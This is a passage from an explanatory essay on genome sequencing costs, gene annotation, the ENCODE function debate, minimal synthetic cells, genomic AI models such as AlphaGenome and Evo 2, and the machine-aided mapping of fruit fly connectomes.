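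The price of sequencing was already falling fast during the project. The project had aimed for 25 cents per finished letter of DNA, and by November 2002 it was paying less than nine, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. NHGRI estimated that sequencing the genome again in 2003 with the same kind of machine would have cost about $50 million, a tenth or less of what it cost the first time.

NHGRI has also tracked what its sequencing centres would spend on a human-sized genome. Its series runs from September 2001 to May 2022:

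| Date | Cost per genome | Type of machine |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | Sanger |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | Sanger |
| January 2008 | About $3 million | Second-generation |
| Late 2015 | Under $1,500 | Second-generation |
| May 2022 | $525 | Second-generation |

The cost of sequencing fell about 180,000-fold in total. In the first six years it fell 13-fold, entirely from running the Sanger method better. It halved roughly every 20 months in that period, slightly faster than the two years usually given for computer chips under Moore's law.

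In January 2008 the centres switched to second-generation machines, and the cost more than halved in a single quarter. A Sanger machine sends each fragment through its own tube. The most successful of the new machines fix millions of fragments to a glass surface, add one letter to all of them at once, photograph the colours and repeat. The reads were much shorter, only 75 to 150 letters on the most common models, but far more numerous. From October 2007 to May 2022 the cost fell by a factor of about 13,600. If it had kept halving every 20 months instead, it would still have fallen greatly, but a genome in 2022 would have cost around $15,000, almost 30 times the actual cost. The new machines also improved gradually after 2008, so the switch doesn't account for all of the later fall.

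NHGRI's cost figures include labour, chemicals, equipment and the first stage of data processing, but not assembly, quality control or interpreting the sequence. They also cover only draft genomes. In 2006, NHGRI put the cost of a high-quality draft at about $14 million, and finishing it would have raised the total to $20–25 million. Hardly anyone who sequences a person's genome today pays for finishing, which is one reason sequencing is so cheap.

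### The value of having a reference

Later genomes were also cheaper because someone had already assembled one. Short reads are very hard to assemble from scratch because many repeats are longer than 100 letters, and trying tends to produce many disconnected fragments. With a reference genome, software only has to find where each read fits best, which is called alignment. In a random sequence of three billion letters, a given string of 16 letters would appear less than once on average, since there are about 4.3 billion possible strings of that length. Real DNA is far more repetitive, but a read of 100 letters still has only one good match in most of the genome. More than 99 per cent of the letters should agree with the reference, and those that don't may be genuine differences between people.

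In its cost series, NHGRI assumed that Sanger machines would produce enough reads to assemble a genome. Since January 2008 it has assumed that a human reference is available, and it says that a species without one would need higher coverage. The $95 million and $525 figures are therefore costs for different tasks. The second is so low partly because governments and charities had already spent $500 million or more on the reference.

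Mistakes in the reference affect every genome that researchers align to it. The version in general use before 2022 sometimes showed two near-identical stretches as one. Reads from both then aligned to the same place, and the small differences between the stretches looked like variants that everybody carried. Reads from DNA missing from the reference failed to align or aligned to the wrong place. Taylor and colleagues report that the complete sequence reduced both problems. In its newly added regions, long reads revealed more than a million single-letter variants per person, of which short reads could find only 4 or 5 per cent.

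As long reads have improved, researchers have gone back to assembling genomes from scratch. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics*, a 2026 review, describes a project that did this for 65 people, keeping the chromosomes from each parent separate. The project completed 39 per cent of the chromosomes from end to end. Other researchers are combining such assemblies into a "pangenome", a reference built from many people instead of one. According to Taylor and colleagues, the pangenome's first draft added 119 million letters of euchromatin that vary between people and were missing from the old reference.

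## Genome annotation: finding the genes and what they do

The Human Genome Project aimed to sequence human DNA and locate every gene in it. Salzberg (2018), in *Open questions*, recalls that scientists expected to find the genes fairly quickly once they had the sequence. The sequence has been complete since 2022, but annotators still revise the list of genes several times a year. For thousands of entries, nobody knows what the gene does or whether it does anything.

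### Programs and curators

To use a gene, a cell first copies it into a transcript made of RNA, a molecule closely related to DNA. For most human genes, the cell then cuts stretches called introns out of the transcript and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. If the gene codes for a protein, the cell reads the joined exons three letters at a time, from a start triplet to a stop triplet. The cell can often join the exons in several combinations, so one gene may yield a dozen different transcripts. An annotator has to mark where each exon begins and ends and which combinations cells actually produce.

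Genes are easier to find in bacteria, which have hardly any introns. Three of the 64 possible triplets are stop signals, so the chance that *n* random triplets in a row contain no stop is (61/64)ⁿ. For 300 triplets, a typical length for a bacterial gene, that chance is less than one in a million, so a run of that length without a stop is almost certainly a gene. But a typical human exon has only about 50 triplets, and 9 per cent of random stretches of that length contain no stop. Because the human genome has three billion letters, millions of these false candidates occur by chance.

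Gene-finding programs therefore need other clues. Zerbino, Frankish and Flicek (2020), in *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, describe the clues that early programs used. GENSCAN used the DNA alone, with a statistical model of the signals that cells use to recognise genes and exons. TWINSCAN also compared species, because a stretch that has changed little since two species separated probably does something useful. Other programs took RNA extracted from cells and searched the genome for matching stretches. A match shows that cells copy that stretch into RNA, but it doesn't show why they do.

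Human annotators settle the hard cases. The HAVANA team, which began at the Sanger Institute near Cambridge, produced the manual annotation at the core of GENCODE, one of the two main catalogues of human genes. Harrow, Denoeud and colleagues (2006) describe the team's routine in *GENCODE*. Computers first searched for matching RNA and proteins. An annotator then opened a region of the genome in a graphical editor, examined the matches, consulted the literature where necessary and built each transcript exon by exon. Annotators could see the programs' predictions but did not count them as evidence, so that one program's mistake would not spread. According to Zerbino and colleagues, the first pass through the human genome took about 13 years.

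In 2005 researchers compared the best programs' annotations with the curators' on 44 regions that make up one per cent of the genome. The most successful program found a correct transcript for 70 per cent of the genes, and the best score fell to 45 per cent when alternative transcripts were also counted. Some of the mistakes resembled merge errors in tracing neurons. Where several near-identical genes lay side by side, a program might join exons from different copies into a single gene that does not exist. Programs also predicted proteins from pseudogenes, which are broken copies of genes.

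Harrow and colleagues then checked whether the curators had missed anything. They took 1,215 pairs of exons that only the programs had predicted and looked for the corresponding RNA in 24 tissues. They confirmed 14 of these pairs, compared with 84 of the 96 control pairs from the curators' own annotation.

Gene-finding programs have improved a great deal since then. *Tiberius* presents a neural network that finds genes from DNA alone. It scores 62 per cent on the human genome, on a measure that penalises both missed and false genes, while the next best program of its kind scores 21 per cent. In a second mode, Tiberius gets the full exon structure right for two out of three human genes. It processes the genome in under two hours, but a catalogue with a third of the genes wrong would be of little use to a doctor. Comparing those two hours with 13 years of manual work also gives the curators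 too little credit, because programs of this type learn from existing annotations. Zerbino and colleagues had suggested that manual annotation would be valuable as training data.

GENCODE's annotators now supervise programs more than they build transcripts. *GENCODE 2025* (Mudge, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that turns long RNA reads into finished transcripts. The team adjusted the pipeline repeatedly until its output approached manual quality, then used it to add more than 140,000 human transcripts. They consider it impractical to annotate further human genomes by hand. Software can copy most annotations from the reference to a new genome, but it struggles with duplicated regions and DNA that the reference lacks.

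### The shrinking gene count

Estimates of the number of human genes have fallen by about four fifths since 1990. Most of the figures below come from Salzberg's article and from *CHESS*, which describes a rival gene catalogue. The estimate of 120,000 comes from *Pseudogene-derived lncRNAs*.

| Year | Estimated genes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100,000 | Assumption at the start of the Human Genome Project |
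| 2000 | 120,000 | Fragments of RNA |
| 2001 | 31,000 | The public draft |
| 2001 | 26,588, plus about 12,000 with weak support | Celera's draft |
| 2004 | 24,000 | The finished sequence |
| 2007 | 20,500 | Comparison with other species |
| 2014 | 19,000 | Proteins detected in cells |
| 2026 | 19,442 | GENCODE release 50 |

Counting RNA fragments tends to overestimate the number of genes, since two fragments of one gene can look like two genes. After 2001 the gene count fell mainly because annotators removed early computer predictions that experiments and comparisons between species did not support. It has risen slightly in recent releases, as annotators look for very short genes that earlier searches missed.

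The number of human protein-coding genes looks more settled than the list of them. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, merged the three main catalogues and found 21,871 genes that at least one lists as protein-coding. The catalogues disagree about 2,603 of them, almost one in eight. About 1,100 of these disagreements arise because curators have different rules for counting fragments of immune-system genes and transcripts that run across two neighbouring genes, which leaves about 1,500 real disputes. Maquedano and colleagues think that as many as 3,000 of the 21,871 genes may not code for proteins. Their track record is reasonably good. They flagged 2,001 genes as doubtful in 2014, and GENCODE's curators have since withdrawn or reclassified 908 of them.

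Wrong entries are hard to remove because nobody can prove that a stretch of DNA never produces a useful protein. *URAD* is a gene for an enzyme that breaks down uric acid in other mammals. Humans lack that chemical pathway, and nobody has found the human protein, but the gene is intact and cells copy it into RNA. GENCODE therefore still lists it as protein-coding, in case it does something else. Biologists long regarded *MYH16*, a muscle gene, as a pseudogene and linked its loss to the small human jaw, until newer data showed that cells make a shortened protein from it. Mudge and colleagues say that its function "remains obscure" and that they decide such cases on the balance of probability.

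The number of RNA genes, which cells copy into RNA but do not translate into protein, is much less certain. GENCODE (2026) release 50, published in June, lists 35,885 long non-coding RNA genes, almost twice as many as in 2022. That figure includes 1,019 entries labelled "to be experimentally confirmed". Amaral, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues (2023) report in *The status of the human gene catalogue* that databases of such genes overlap relatively little.

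The definition of a gene is also a problem. Annotators conventionally treat overlapping transcripts as belonging to one gene, with a gap before the next. But the more RNA researchers sequence, the more transcripts they find that run from one gene into its neighbour. If annotators applied the convention strictly, each chromosome could eventually become a single "super gene", which would be useless. In this respect genes are more like the features of a language model than like cells, because people have to decide where one stops and another starts.

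### ENCODE and the meaning of function

An annotator can often locate a gene without learning what it does. For protein-coding genes the sequence helps, because a new protein may resemble one already studied. Biologists can often recognise a cell-membrane receptor this way. Amaral and colleagues note that no validated method of this kind exists for non-coding RNA. A few non-coding RNA genes are well understood, including *XIST*, which shuts down one of the two X chromosomes in female cells. Many others are named after a neighbouring gene that may be unrelated to them.

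ENCODE, a consortium that NHGRI has funded since 2003, set out to find every functional element in the human genome, including the switches that control genes. In September 2012 its researchers published results from 1,640 data sets covering 147 cell types, and assigned biochemical functions to 80 per cent of the genome. Many newspapers reported this as the end of "junk DNA", the idea that most human DNA does nothing useful.

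The figure depended on a very broad definition of function. As *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders* summarises it, a stretch of DNA counted as functional if it took part in at least one biochemical event in at least one cell type. The event could be copying into RNA or a change in chromatin, the mixture of DNA and protein that makes up a chromosome. A stretch that one type of cancer cell copied into RNA by accident would therefore have counted.

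The evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and his colleagues published a scathing reply in 2013, arguing that ENCODE had confused functions with effects. A heart pumps blood, makes a noise and adds about 300 grams to a person's weight, but natural selection preserves hearts because they pump. By the same reasoning, a stretch of DNA has a function only if natural selection tends to remove mutations that damage it. Comparisons between species suggested that this was true of less than 10 per cent of the genome. If 80 per cent had a function, at least 70 per cent would have to be useful yet unharmed by any mutation, which Graur and his colleagues thought absurd.

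Mattick and Dinger (2013) defended ENCODE in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, objecting that the comparisons between species were circular. Researchers judge whether a stretch has changed unusually slowly by comparing it with DNA that they assume has no function, largely the remains of transposons (sequences that once copied themselves around the genome). If some of those remains are useful, the comparison understates how much of the genome is functional. Mattick and Dinger also pointed out that switches can change more freely than protein-coding sequence and still work.

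These criticisms of the exact percentage are fair, but they would have to account for a very large gap. Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, still thought it plausible that 90 per cent of human DNA is biochemically active without contributing to fitness through its sequence. They compared the human genome with those of other vertebrates. Some lungfish have more than ten times as much DNA as humans, while a pufferfish has about an eighth as much, and it is hard to see why a lungfish would need so much more functional DNA. Mattick and Dinger attributed such differences to duplicated genomes and varying amounts of repeats, but that leaves open whether the extra DNA does anything.

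ENCODE's definition could be used to identify where in the genome biochemical activity occurs and in which cells, so other researchers know where to look, but not to show that losing the activity would cause harm. Graur's definition picks out DNA in which changes have been harmful over many generations, but it doesn't reveal what the DNA does. It can also miss a function that evolved recently, or one that depends on the length of a stretch of DNA rather than its sequence.

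Deleting DNA is a more direct test of whether it matters. In 2004 Marcelo Nóbrega and colleagues removed two gene-free stretches from mice, totaling more than two million letters, and found nothing wrong with the animals. This is evidence against treating all DNA as useful, but the deleted stretches included over a thousand sequences that mice share with humans. Either those sequences matter only in conditions that laboratory mice never encounter, or conservation between species is also an imperfect guide to function.

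ENCODE's researchers have since changed their wording. *Perspectives on ENCODE* describes nearly a million "candidate" regulatory elements in the human genome that "may" have functional roles. The same distinction between activity and function applies when interpretability researchers label a feature by the text that activates it, because that activity does not show that the model uses the feature.

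### A bacterium with nothing to spare

A genome stripped of everything unnecessary should be much easier to explain than the cluttered human genome. Craig Venter's institute built one in 2016. The researchers started from JCVI-syn1.0, a bacterium with a synthetic copy of the *Mycoplasma mycoides* genome, which has about 900 genes. They first designed a smaller genome using what biologists already knew about each gene. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that this design did not produce a living cell.

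The team then turned to trial and error, inserting pieces of DNA at random to disrupt the genes of JCVI-syn1.0 and observing which ones the cell could lose. In four rounds, they found 240 genes the cell could not live without, 229 whose loss slowed its growth to some degree, and 432 it could do without. Pairs of genes complicated the work, because a cell may survive losing either gene but not both.

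The final version, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes, fewer than any known natural bacterium that can reproduce by itself. Nearly all are necessary for life or healthy growth, although the team kept a few others because they made the genome easier to build. The team had assembled the genome themselves and had its complete sequence, but according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, biologists could not give a specific function for 149 of the genes, almost a third. For 79 of those, they could not name even a broad category.

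Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, suggested one reason. Biologists tend to look for the functions that life requires in principle, such as copying DNA or making proteins. A real cell also needs improvised fixes for the awkward physical properties of its materials, which an abstract list of life's requirements leaves out. Danchin and Fang advised looking for these fixes as an engineer would, by asking what could go wrong in the cell.

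Biologists have made progress since 2016. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* describes a computational study that assigned presumed functions to 66 of the 149 unexplained genes, including 24 that may encode transporters, which move substances across the cell membrane. By a more recent count, in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, about 15 per cent of the cell's 438 proteins, or roughly 65, remain unexplained. The researchers predicted functions for about a quarter of those, some related to bacterial immune systems. So more than half of the original 149 now have an assigned function, but many of these assignments are predictions that nobody has confirmed by experiment.

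Syn3.0 grew slowly and often formed long filaments, so researchers put 19 genes back. The result, JCVI-syn3A, is the subject of the most complete simulations of a living cell. One simulates the whole cell in three dimensions as it grows, copies its DNA and divides. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* uses the average of 50 runs, in which the cell finishes copying its DNA after 50 minutes, doubles its volume by 65 minutes and completes its cycle at 105 minutes. Simulations that track individual molecules are less advanced. The one in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* contains 7,193 proteins but represents a cell with half the real diameter and about an eighth of the volume.

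This is much further than anyone has got with the roundworm. But the simulation cannot fill the gaps in the annotation. A modeller can include the protein made from a gene whose function is unknown, and the energy used to make it, but not a reaction that nobody has identified. Deleting such a gene would therefore probably not harm the simulated cell, even though it might kill the real one.

### Neglected genes and uncertain variants

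Some genes remain unexplained because few people have studied them. Researchers tend to work on well-known proteins, for which tools and funding exist. Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023), in *Functional unknomics*, built a database that ranks proteins by how little anyone knows about them, and called the neglected ones the "unknome". They then picked 260 little-known genes that flies share with humans and reduced the activity of each in fruit flies.

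Some of the flies died, which showed that the gene was essential. The researchers tested the others for fertility, development, movement, resistance to stress and the ability to clear damaged proteins, and found genes that affected each of these. They then disrupted selected genes directly and confirmed, among other things, a new component of Notch signalling, a system that cells use to influence their neighbours' development. By working through a list, a single team found functions that decades of research had missed. But their experiments mostly showed what goes wrong without a gene, and finding out how its protein works takes longer.

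Even the best-studied organisms have an unknome, the set of genes whose role is unknown. *PomBase in 2026* counts 616 such genes among the 5,058 protein-coding genes of fission yeast, which biologists have studied for decades. The curators use a lenient standard, counting a gene as known once they can assign it to any broad process in the cell.

Doctors face the same problem with single letters of DNA. Each person's genome differs from the reference at three to four million places, and only a few of these differences cause disease. *Congenital hearing loss* lists the five classes that clinical laboratories use for variants: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. Researchers have found about four million missense variants, which change one amino acid in a protein. According to *Reclassification of VUS in BRCA1 and BRCA2*, only about 2 per cent of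 these are clearly classified as benign or pathogenic.

Some variants of the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The genes' proteins help repair DNA, but a doctor can't tell from this whether a particular variant prevents the repair. In one study, cancer-free patients with an uncertain result were more likely to have surgery than patients without one, although many of the variants later proved harmless. A later meta-study did not find a significant number of patients who received the wrong treatment.

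A faulty annotation can also hide the cause of a disease. Amaral and colleagues describe a patient with seizures whose test came back negative because the catalogue lacked some exons of the gene *CDKL5*. The patient got a diagnosis only after annotators added them.

### AlphaGenome and Evo 2

A model that could predict the effect of any change in DNA would be very useful to these patients, even if nobody understood how it worked. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome is the most ambitious attempt to build one for the DNA that controls genes. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts the results of thousands of laboratory measurements along them. These include how much RNA cells make from each gene, where they cut and join it, which proteins bind to the DNA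 and which parts of a chromosome touch each other. To assess a variant, a researcher runs the model once with the usual letter and once with the changed one, then compares the predictions. A million letters is long enough to include distant switches such as the one for lactase.

AlphaGenome matched or beat the best earlier models in nearly all of 26 tests of how well it predicts the effects of variants. This result is relative to those models, and some of the tasks remain difficult. According to a review, *AlphaGenome*, the model still has trouble predicting how exons are joined differently in different tissues. It also predicts molecular measurements rather than illnesses, so it could predict a 20 per cent drop in one gene's RNA but not whether that drop would make a person ill.

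Evo 2's approach is much closer to a language model's. It learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on trillions of letters from all domains of life. Researchers can assess a variant without disease labels by measuring how much it lowers the probability the model assigns to the sequence. A large drop suggests that evolution seldom tolerates such a change.

*Beyond the Black Box* independently tested a seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on *ACVRL1*, a gene in which some variants cause abnormal blood vessels. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen harmful variant as worse than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Evo 2 scored 0.797, but only 13 of the 309 variants were harmless, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.92. On 39 variants that several programs could score, Evo 2 reached 0.708 and AlphaMissense,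 which was built specifically for missense variants, reached 0.935. This is one gene and a small sample, but a doctor should not rely on Evo 2 alone to decide whether a variant is harmful.

Genomic models can also help people make deliberate changes. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers used Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, to design new genes. Bacterial genes with related functions often lie next to each other, so the researchers gave Evo the DNA around a known type of gene and had it generate what might come next.

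These models therefore go some way towards two of the three tests of an explanation, since they predict responses to changes and can guide new ones. They fail the test of brevity, because nobody can reason with seven billion parameters. A model's predictions do not explain to a biologist why a variant is harmful, but they can make the explanation easier to find. A researcher can use the model to change each letter near a gene in turn and see which ones matter, which would take far longer in cells. When AlphaGenome's developers examined mutations near *TAL1*, a gene involved in leukaemia, the model predicted that the mutations would switch the gene on by creating a place for a particular protein to bind, a mechanism that laboratory work had already established.

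Researchers have also used mechanistic interpretability to look inside the models. Evo 2's developers trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and found a feature that responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* tests that feature on other genomes. The label "prophage" fit fairly well in some of them, where the feature was active in the right places, but poorly in others, where it was noisy or responded to the wrong DNA. As a prophage detector, the feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, slightly worse than a classifier trained on Evo 2 (0.680).

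ProCapNet, a smaller network from Stanford University, has given clearer results on the narrower problem of predicting the exact DNA letter where cells start copying a gene. Researchers examined which letters its predictions depend on and extracted a list of short sequence patterns that mark these starting points, some already known and some new variants. A biologist can read the list and test a pattern by altering it in a cell. Mudge and colleagues report that GENCODE's annotators now use the network to correct the starting points of genes in the catalogue.

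## The fruit fly connectome: machine segmentation and human correction

An adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, has about 140,000 neurons in its brain and another 20,000 in its ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. At the Cambridge team's roundworm rate of 20 neurons a year, tracing them all would take 8,000 years. Yet between 2020 and 2026 biologists published four large maps of this nervous system, each from a single fly. Software traced the neurons in all four, and people corrected its mistakes.

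*A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the hemibrain, the first of these three connectomes, which maps about 25,000 neurons in roughly half of a female's central brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons in FlyWire, which covers the whole brain of another female. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) reports 155,916 neurons in BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), which comes from a third female. That total includes about 5,000 neurons that proofreaders had corrected only roughly.

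The fourth map shows a male's brain and nerve cord. With 166,691 neurons, it is the largest brain map so far by neuron count, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) described the map in a preprint, and the final paper appeared in *Cell* in September 2026.

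### From tissue to images

The finest fibres in a fly's brain are usually about 50 nanometres across, and a few are only 15. For FlyWire and BANC, microscopists cut the tissue into slices 40 to 50 nanometres thick and passed electrons through each one, much as Nichol Thomson had done with the worm. The BANC team collected 7,010 slices on a reel of tape that fed them through the microscope. They lost only ten completely, and no two of those were neighbours. This made tracing easier, because a fibre is much easier to follow across one missing slice than across several.

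The hemibrain and the male map used a slower imaging method with finer depth resolution. A heated diamond knife cut the tissue into slabs 20 micrometres thick. An ion beam then shaved about 8 nanometres at a time off each slab, and an electron microscope photographed each newly exposed surface. This destroys the tissue, but the resulting voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, measure 8 nanometres on each side. Seven machines took 13 months to image the male fly and produced 160 trillion voxels.

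Cutting and handling warp the tissue, so software has to bend each image until its features line up with those in the next. FlyWire's developers trained a neural network to estimate how far each patch had shifted. Their images, which another group had published in 2018, turned out to be mirror-reversed. Several researchers became suspicious when the cells connected to a lopsided brain structure appeared on the wrong side.

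### Flood-filling networks

Segmentation, the division of the images into separate cells, used to take at least two steps. A neural network marked the likely cell boundaries, and another program grouped the voxels between them. In *Flood-Filling Networks*, Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues (2016) objected that the network learned to find boundaries without regard to how the second program would use them. A small gap in a predicted boundary could lead that program to merge two cells. The researchers instead proposed a single network that fills in one cell at a time.

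The software starts from a voxel that is far from any apparent boundary and so probably well inside a cell. The network receives a small block of the image around that point, 33 × 33 × 17 voxels in the original version, and a second block, called a mask, that marks the voxels assigned to the cell so far. At first, the mask marks only the starting voxel. The network then estimates the probability that each voxel in the block belongs to the same cell. Wherever that probability reaches 0.9 some distance from the centre, the software moves the block there and runs the network again with the updated mask. This extends the cell branch by branch until there are no new positions to visit, and the software then starts on another cell.

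Once the network has given a voxel a probability below 0.5, later passes cannot raise it. By design, this makes the software more likely to leave a cell in pieces than to join it to a neighbour.

Flood-filling networks learn from examples that people have segmented by hand. For the hemibrain, these examples came from two slabs and contained about five billion voxels. The network did poorly on the other slabs, whose images looked different, so the team used other networks to make those images resemble the training images.

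Flood-filling networks were substantially more accurate than the older approach in their first test, on tissue from a songbird's brain. The hemibrain and male teams both used them. FlyWire used the boundary method, which needs less computing, but its map was about as accurate as the hemibrain after proofreading. People corrected the output in either case, so the choice of network affected the finished map less than one might expect.

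### Why merge errors do more damage

Like the people who traced the worm, segmentation software makes both split errors, which cut a neuron up, and merge errors, which join two. Reducing one kind tends to increase the other, as happened in the hemibrain. In its cautious first segmentation, the expected error-free length of fibre was 163 micrometres, and only 0.25 per cent of the total length lay in pieces that contained a merge. After software joined pieces that seemed to belong together, the error-free length rose to 585 micrometres, but 27.6 per cent of the total length lay in pieces with at least one merge.

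A split often does limited damage. If a small twig is separated from its neuron, the map loses the twig's synapses but shows the rest of the neuron correctly. A merge joins two neurons into a cell that does not exist and assigns all their synapses to it.

The median neuron in the FlyWire brain receives input from 11 others and sends output to 13, counting only connections of at least five synapses. As a rough example, suppose the software merges two such neurons that have no partners in common. The map then shows one cell with 22 inputs and 26 outputs, giving 22 × 26 = 572 routes through it. Only 2 × 11 × 13 = 286 of those routes are real, so half are false. Merging a small neuron with a very large one, such as the visual system cell CT1, which sends output to 6,399 others, would create more false routes.

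Januszewski and colleagues counted the full length of every neuron in a merged piece as wrong when they scored their network. They noted that merges take people much more effort to repair than splits. By 2020, better editing tools had made merges easier to repair. A proofreader who saw an oddly shaped neuron could mark points that belonged to different cells, and the software would immediately divide the shape. Because people could now find and undo bad joins quickly, Scheffer and colleagues could join pieces aggressively.

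### Finding the synapses

A typical fly synapse has one sending site, marked by a T-shaped structure, and several receiving sites on neighbouring cells. The hemibrain has more than 60 million receiving sites. Scheffer and colleagues estimated that checking them by hand, at 1,000 a day, would take one person over 230 working years. They used neural networks to detect the synapses instead, and the later projects did the same.

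The networks make many mistakes. In the male map, about 82 per cent of the connections they detected were real, and they found about 81 per cent of the real ones. Both figures are close to what Scheffer and colleagues report for human proofreaders identifying receiving sites. False detections seldom accumulate between the same two neurons, so Dorkenwald and colleagues ignored connections with fewer than five synapses in most of their analysis. This cutoff removes many errors, but also some real but weak connections.

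FlyWire also includes a neural network's predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. In tests, the predictions were right for 94 per cent of neurons. Researchers can use the neurotransmitter to infer, provisionally, whether a neuron excites or inhibits its partners. The worm's wiring diagram lacked this information.

### How FlyWire shared the editing

FlyWire began in 2019 and soon opened its segmentation to any fruit fly researcher who wanted to help correct it. Laboratories mostly corrected the neurons they planned to study. The editing system, which *CAVE* describes, let many people work on the same data at once and could retrieve the map as it stood at any earlier time. Laboratories could therefore publish reproducible analyses while proofreaders were still changing the neurons involved. Several groups published studies of finished parts long before the whole brain was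 done.

New proofreaders took a tutorial, practised on a copy of the data and had to pass a check before they could edit the real map. FlyWire also invited the top 100 players of Eyewire, an online game in which people trace neurons. These volunteers wrote their own guide to the fly's cell types and built software add-ons for the other proofreaders.

But paid proofreaders, not volunteers or visiting scientists, handled most of the segments. They worked at Princeton, at Cambridge and at two companies, SixEleven in the Philippines and ariadne.ai in Switzerland, and had practised on an average of more than 200 cells each. The male map depended even more on specialists, with 29 expert proofreaders working on it over three years.

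FlyWire's professional team began with the pieces in the central brain that contained a cell nucleus. They removed anything that belonged to another cell and extended each neuron as far as they could. Next they worked through the remaining pieces in order of synapse count, down to 100 synapses. They concentrated on the thicker branches that form each neuron's backbone, and added fine twigs only when they came across them or when somebody wanted them.

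To check the result, expert proofreaders reviewed 826 randomly chosen neurons again, without knowing which ones were part of the test. The original versions scored 99.2 per cent by volume, on a measure that penalises both missing and extra material. This is strong evidence that the backbones are right, but much weaker evidence about the twigs, which carry most of the receiving sites despite taking up little volume.

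### Half an hour per neuron

FlyWire's labour estimate is simple to reproduce. Proofreaders made 3,013,513 edits, at an average of 79 seconds each, which comes to about 66,000 hours, or 33.1 person-years of 2,000 hours. Using the same working year for the other projects gives these figures:

| Map | Neurons | Person-years of proofreading | Time per neuron | Detected synapses with both cells identified |
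|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain | About 25,000 | More than 50 | At least 4 hours | 35% |
| FlyWire | 139,255 | 33.1 | 29 minutes | 42% |
| BANC | 155,916 | 38.6 | 30 minutes | 18% |
| Male | 166,691 | 44 | 32 minutes | 40% |

The totals for the three later projects agree closely, but they do not measure quite the same thing. FlyWire's team timed 29,135 early tasks and adjusted the average, because tasks that needed only a few edits took longer per edit. The team calls any such total a rough estimate. Berg and colleagues worked from edit logs and task records, so their total may include checking that led to no edit. BANC's 38.6 person-years cover 155 people who each made at least 100 edits over about three and a half years.

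The projects also got different amounts of detail from the same half hour of proofreading. BANC has far fewer synapses with a known cell on both sides than FlyWire or the male map. All these totals cover only proofreading, not imaging the flies or building the software.

The drop from four hours in the hemibrain to half an hour in FlyWire also exaggerates the progress. More than half of FlyWire's neurons lie entirely within the optic lobes, the parts of the brain behind the eyes, which the hemibrain mostly leaves out. Neurons in the lobes average 0.69 millimetres of fibre, compared with 2.13 millimetres in the central brain, so there is less of each one to correct.

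If we divide the labour by connections instead, the gain from the hemibrain to FlyWire is fourfold, not eightfold. The hemibrain team obtained about 200 synapses between identified neurons for each hour of proofreading, and FlyWire about 820. BANC comes to about 500 and the male map to about 1,400, so the later projects no longer agree on this measure. Connections are not an ideal unit either, since the count depends on how many synapses the software detects. It found 312 million in the male and 218 million in BANC, although both maps include a brain and a nerve cord.

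Half an hour is therefore a reasonable estimate of the time needed to correct the main branches of an average fly neuron after software had traced it. The time saved over manual tracing is much larger than these uncertainties. *CAVE* estimates that proofreading is 10 to 100 times faster than tracing by hand, so FlyWire would have needed between 330 and 3,300 person-years of manual tracing.

### What "complete" leaves open

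These maps include nearly all the neurons but are much less complete in their connections. In BANC, 74 per cent of the sending sites belong to an identified cell, but only 23 per cent of the receiving sites do. A connection is useful only if both ends are known, which is true of 18 per cent of BANC's connections. The figure is higher in the other maps but still below half. Most of the unassigned receiving sites are on twigs that nobody has attached to a neuron. The male map has 84.6 million loose fragments, most with very few synapses.

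Attaching the remaining fragments by hand would be slow. Dorkenwald and colleagues calculated that raising the share of attached receiving sites in FlyWire from 44.7 to 50 per cent would mean proofreading more than 700,000 additional fragments. At 79 seconds each, that would take nearly eight person-years. They concluded that further gains would have to come from better images and software. The team working on the male fly had already let a program attach about 200,000 fragments without a person checking each one, which saved an estimated four person-years.

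If BANC lost synapses at random, a connection with 20 detected synapses would appear in the map with three or four. Strong connections would look weaker and many weak ones would be missing, but the relative strengths would be roughly right. Bates and colleagues did find that connection strengths between cell types, measured as proportions, agreed well with those in earlier maps.

Some losses, however, are systematic. Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells, average about 37 outgoing synapses in BANC and about 200 in FlyWire, probably because BANC's software has trouble detecting this type of synapse. The BANC specimen also lacks the lamina, the first relay behind the eye, which accounts for most of the roughly 9,400 missing cells. Neither FlyWire nor the hemibrain includes gap junctions, because the images are not sharp enough to show them reliably.

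### Reusing the labels

After proofreaders reconstruct a neuron, researchers assign it to a cell type, a group of neurons with similar shapes and connections. The hemibrain team had to define most of its types from scratch, using half of one brain. Because most fly cell types recur from one animal to the next, later teams could compare new neurons with labelled ones, much as geneticists align a new genome to a reference.

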